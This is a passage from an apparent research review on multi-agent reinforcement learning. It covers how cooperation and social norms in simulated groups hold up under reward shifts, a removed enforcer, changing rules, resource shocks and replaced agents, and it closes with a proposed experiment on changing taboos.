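The dips came when the multiplier was close to zero, which happens near rounds 785, 2,356 and 3,927 according to the formula. Every action then earns almost the same, so there is briefly no dilemma to learn from. DRIVE soon returned to its earlier level of cooperation, though Altmann and colleagues show this in learning curves and don't give a recovery time.

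When rewards did not change, MATE did about as well as DRIVE, cooperating slightly less in four-player Coin and slightly more in the apple commons. LIO withstood all four schedules in four-player Coin but cooperated much less in the other games. The required token size explains why MATE failed when rewards grew, but not why it failed when they shrank, since a token of 1 was then more than large enough. In that case, the tokens may have outweighed the game's own rewards. The experiments provide little evidence about shifts, because the only shift tested was 0.001.

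This case is closest to the false alarm, where the best of the three ways to cope with a shift is to carry on as before. Cooperation was the right behaviour at both the start and the end of training.

DRIVE also works without a norm. The agents compare rewards, and nothing in the exchange marks an act as approved or disapproved. Altmann and colleagues say that DRIVE doesn't confuse legitimate differences in reward with exploitation, but the formula contains only rewards, so, like the envy term, it can penalise an agent that merely found a better patch of apples.

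The exchange also depends on honesty. A defector reveals that it defected by sending its high reward to its victim. If it stayed silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it would keep its reward of 0 and the victim would be left with −3. The agents can't stay silent, because the researchers programmed them to follow the protocol. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent would also miss later benefits of the exchange. They concede, however, that no method based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

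### Switching off the enforcer

A group can also lose its enforcement while everything else stays the same. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained two agents under a separate planning agent that could reward or punish them by up to 3 points. The planner chose each reward or punishment by predicting how it would change the players' next learning step, much as LIO later did. The players learned to cooperate in all three games with the planner, but not without it.

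The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once defection had become rare, it was cheaper to punish the few defections than to reward everyone else, so the planner switched to punishment and its payments shrank towards zero. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers turned it off:

| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Without the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | Cooperation lasts |
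| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | One or both players defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | One or both players defect |

As with gifting, players in the Stag Hunt need no more payments once they reach the better equilibrium. In the other two games, only the expectation of punishment made cooperation worthwhile, although the planner was paying out very little by the end. Punishment also became rare in the berry experiment, but nobody has reported what its agents do after losing the beam.

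### A regulator that revises the rule

The payoffs in the DRIVE experiments changed, but the players had no rule to revise. At the 2025 COINE workshop on norms and institutions in multiagent systems, Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, presented a design in which the rule itself changes during training. Five players take turns harvesting a shared resource, each taking up to 1,500 units. After every five turns, a stock of R units grows by

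0.3 × R × (1 − R / 50,000)

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it gains 3,750 per round, or 750 per player. If every player takes the full 1,500 each round starting from that level, the stock runs out in the fifth round.

A sixth agent, the regulator, sets a limit on how much each player may take and a multiplier for the fine on anyone who exceeds it. It sees how much of the resource is left and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. Its reward is the players' total consumption, so it does best by keeping the resource productive. The players see the current limit and multiplier before each turn, much as they would see an altar whose content changes. However, the environment collects the fines, and the players never punish one another.

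In one experiment, Cheang and colleagues varied how often the regulator could act, and ran each version ten times:

- With an update every 50 steps, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, then fell by about a third around episode 4,000. The researchers suspect unstable training.
- With an update every 100 steps, consumption stabilised at a high level.
- With an update every 200 steps, it did not stabilise at that level.
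- With an update every 500 steps, it never reached that level.

Over the maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, the resource can grow by about 750,000 units if the stock stays at its best level. The most active regulator therefore got the players to about four fifths of that amount before the fall.

Cheang and colleagues think frequent updates let the regulator correct problems before they become severe. But players who ignore the limit can empty the resource within 25 steps, before even the most active regulator can respond. To prevent this, the regulator needs to learn in advance which limits work, and that takes practice. A regulator that acts every 500 steps makes at most two decisions per episode, while one that acts every 50 makes up to 20. The slow regulators may have done worse because they had less experience, as the researchers note.

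In the second experiment, the fine multiplier stayed fixed. Players with a multiplier of 2 or 3 tended to settle at a higher total consumption than players with 0.5 or 1, probably because larger fines gave them a clearer signal to learn from. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain.

Cheang and colleagues found that frequent revision and harsh fines tended to help, but there was no outside shock to recover from, because the resource grows by the same formula throughout. They could test recovery by halving the growth rate midway through training and measuring how long the regulator takes to find a lower limit and how long the players take to obey it.

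### Lost apples and greedy strangers

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, trained agents in a version of the apple commons, then imposed outside shocks and measured what followed. In one set of tests, apples suddenly vanished, each with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 percent. In another, two greedy bots arrived at step 100 and stayed for 25 to 75 steps.

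Their measure compares a disrupted group with the same kind of group left undisturbed. Let F be the ratio of the two groups' results between the shock and the worst moment after it, and G the same ratio from the worst moment to the end of the recovery period. If the shock comes at time t, the decline lasts Δ₁ and the recovery period lasts Δ₂, the score is

(t + FΔ₁ + GΔ₂) / (t + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

If a shock comes at step 250, the decline lasts 50 steps with F = 0.6, and the recovery lasts 200 steps with G = 0.8, the score is (250 + 30 + 160) / 500 = 0.88. If the same decline and recovery follow a shock at step 50, the score is 0.80, because the formula counts all the time before the shock as perfect. Scores are therefore comparable only between groups that suffer the shock at the same time.

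The researchers calculated such scores for apples, living trees, equality and hunger, then combined them. The combined score was usually lower when apple losses were larger or more frequent. After the bots left, the reinforcement learning agents seemed to keep harvesting as before. Agents built on the language model GPT-4 changed their harvesting pace and moved back towards the expected level of apples, though they coped worse than the reinforcement learning agents when apples vanished.

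The reinforcement learners had finished training before the disruptions, so the test measures how well their policies withstand them, not how quickly the agents learn new ones. The apples may grow back without any change in the agents' behaviour.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a similar score to design the agents' rewards. They ranked 500 episodes of random behaviour by how well the group withstood a loss of apples, and fitted a reward function that gave the better episodes higher totals. They then trained two new agents on this shared reward combined with each agent's own consumption.

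In the final test, the new agents lost apples at step 1,250, apples grew back more slowly for a time from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. The new agents ate the last apple, which ends all regrowth, in 13.2 percent of 500 episodes. Agents trained only on their own consumption ate it much more often. The new agents also ate more apples in total and had higher resilience scores than agents trained only on their own consumption. But their scores were not significantly higher than those of agents trained with QMIX, an established method for training agents as a team.

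In a larger world with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, while the ordinary learners did so in 25, but the difference in resilience scores was not significant. These agents, too, had finished learning before the shocks came. A suitable reward can evidently help a group through a shortage without any rule or punishment, so an experiment on norms and recovery needs a comparison group with well-designed rewards and no norm.

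### Replacing a fifth of the group

In *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018), agents do keep learning after the change. A norm here is an action that everyone chooses. Agents meet their neighbours in a network and, in the basic game, earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't. Supervisors collect reports from the agents below them, then recommend some actions and forbid others.

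In one test, 100 agents settled on a norm by about step 190. The researchers then replaced 20 influential agents with agents that always chose a different action. By about step 450, the rest of the group had adopted that action as the new norm, but the group did not switch when there were many more actions to choose from.

The takeover is surprising given only the basic game's payoffs. An agent that met everyone equally often would earn 0.6 on average by staying with the other 80 and −0.6 by joining the 20. So the replaced agents' position in the network and the advice passed through the supervisors probably mattered more than how many agents were replaced.

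One norm did replace another here, but neither was better for the group, and agents had no way to sanction those who departed from the prevailing norm. The experiment shows that a committed minority can get a group of learners to change norms, but leaves open whether a group can abandon a norm that has stopped working on its own initiative.

### When one norm can displace another

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* uses mathematical analysis rather than a learning experiment. It defines a norm as a prescription of what an agent should do when it sees a signal and a description of what it should expect the other agent to do. Its example is a crossing where two drivers each see a red or green light. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, each gets 0.

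Let b be the probability that both lights are red. Otherwise one is red and one is green. Drivers have a reason to obey the lights only if b is below one half. If b were higher, a driver who saw red would expect the other to stop too, and would do better to go. When b is 0.4, drivers who obey the lights get 2.55 on average, compared with 2.33 in the best equilibrium without signals.

To find which norms last, the paper uses replicator dynamics, a standard model in which successful behaviour spreads. If xₙ is the share of the population that follows norm n, fₙ is what its followers earn and f̄ is the population's average, the share grows at the rate

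fₙ − f̄

A norm that everyone follows is stable if a few agents with a different rule would earn less than the followers do. The paper tests this with the eigenvalues of a matrix, which show whether small departures from the norm grow or die out.

By this test, the opposite norm, going on red and stopping on green, can also be stable. The payoff formulas give:

| | b = 0.20 | b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
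| Everyone obeys the lights | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Everyone does the opposite | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| One driver obeys while the rest do the opposite | 1.40 | 1.28 |

At b = 0.20, everyone would be better off obeying the lights, but the first driver to do so would lose. At b = 0.45, that driver would gain, so the opposite norm is no longer stable. A change in how often the signals appear can therefore destabilize a bad norm even if nobody plans to replace it. Consistent with this, more starting populations in the paper end up with the opposite norm as b falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

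Under the replicator equation, a norm with no followers never gains any, so the paper's account of displacement can't explain where the first drivers to obey the lights would come from. The paper also doesn't calculate how long a transition takes. Its agents don't punish one another, and they follow a norm because they benefit from doing so once others follow it.

### No comparison of many rules with few

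*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) measures how long a simulated population takes to recover from a change in what it ought to approve of. The simulated people use AI systems that are aligned with their values to varying degrees. The researchers suddenly moved the best position for the population by 0.8 units in a random direction. Recovery took longer when the AI systems were more strongly aligned, because they held people to their earlier values, much as a frozen classifier might. Systems that learned faster greatly reduced the delay. The model varies the strength of alignment but not the number of rules.

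No published reinforcement learning experiment seems to have changed the taboo or the harmful act in mid-training and timed the recovery of groups with and without norms. None seems to have compared groups with many rules and groups with few after such a change, either. The 2018 belief shocks remain the only direct test of rule density, and those agents did not learn by trial and error. In 2020, Köster and colleagues named norms that change with the environment as a next step for their work. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) still treats as a conjecture even the claim that, without a shock, populations with established norms "will tend to maintain them".

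The berry world would suit such an experiment. Researchers could make yellow berries poisonous instead of pink ones halfway through training, in populations with no taboo, one taboo or two, and count the steps until agents spent as little time poisoned as before. The populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, so they would have no earlier success to return to, and researchers would have to compare their level of poisoning instead.

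The timing of the switch would also matter, because the second taboo raised the collective return only in the middle of training. If the switch came near the end, when all the punishers are skilled, there might be no difference between one taboo and two.

Since the berry agents can't change the taboo themselves, the researchers would have to move it to yellow berries. The experiment would test whether skilled punishers help a group learn a new rule chosen by someone else, not whether the group can revise its own rules. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that agents rely on learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when that is worth the effort.
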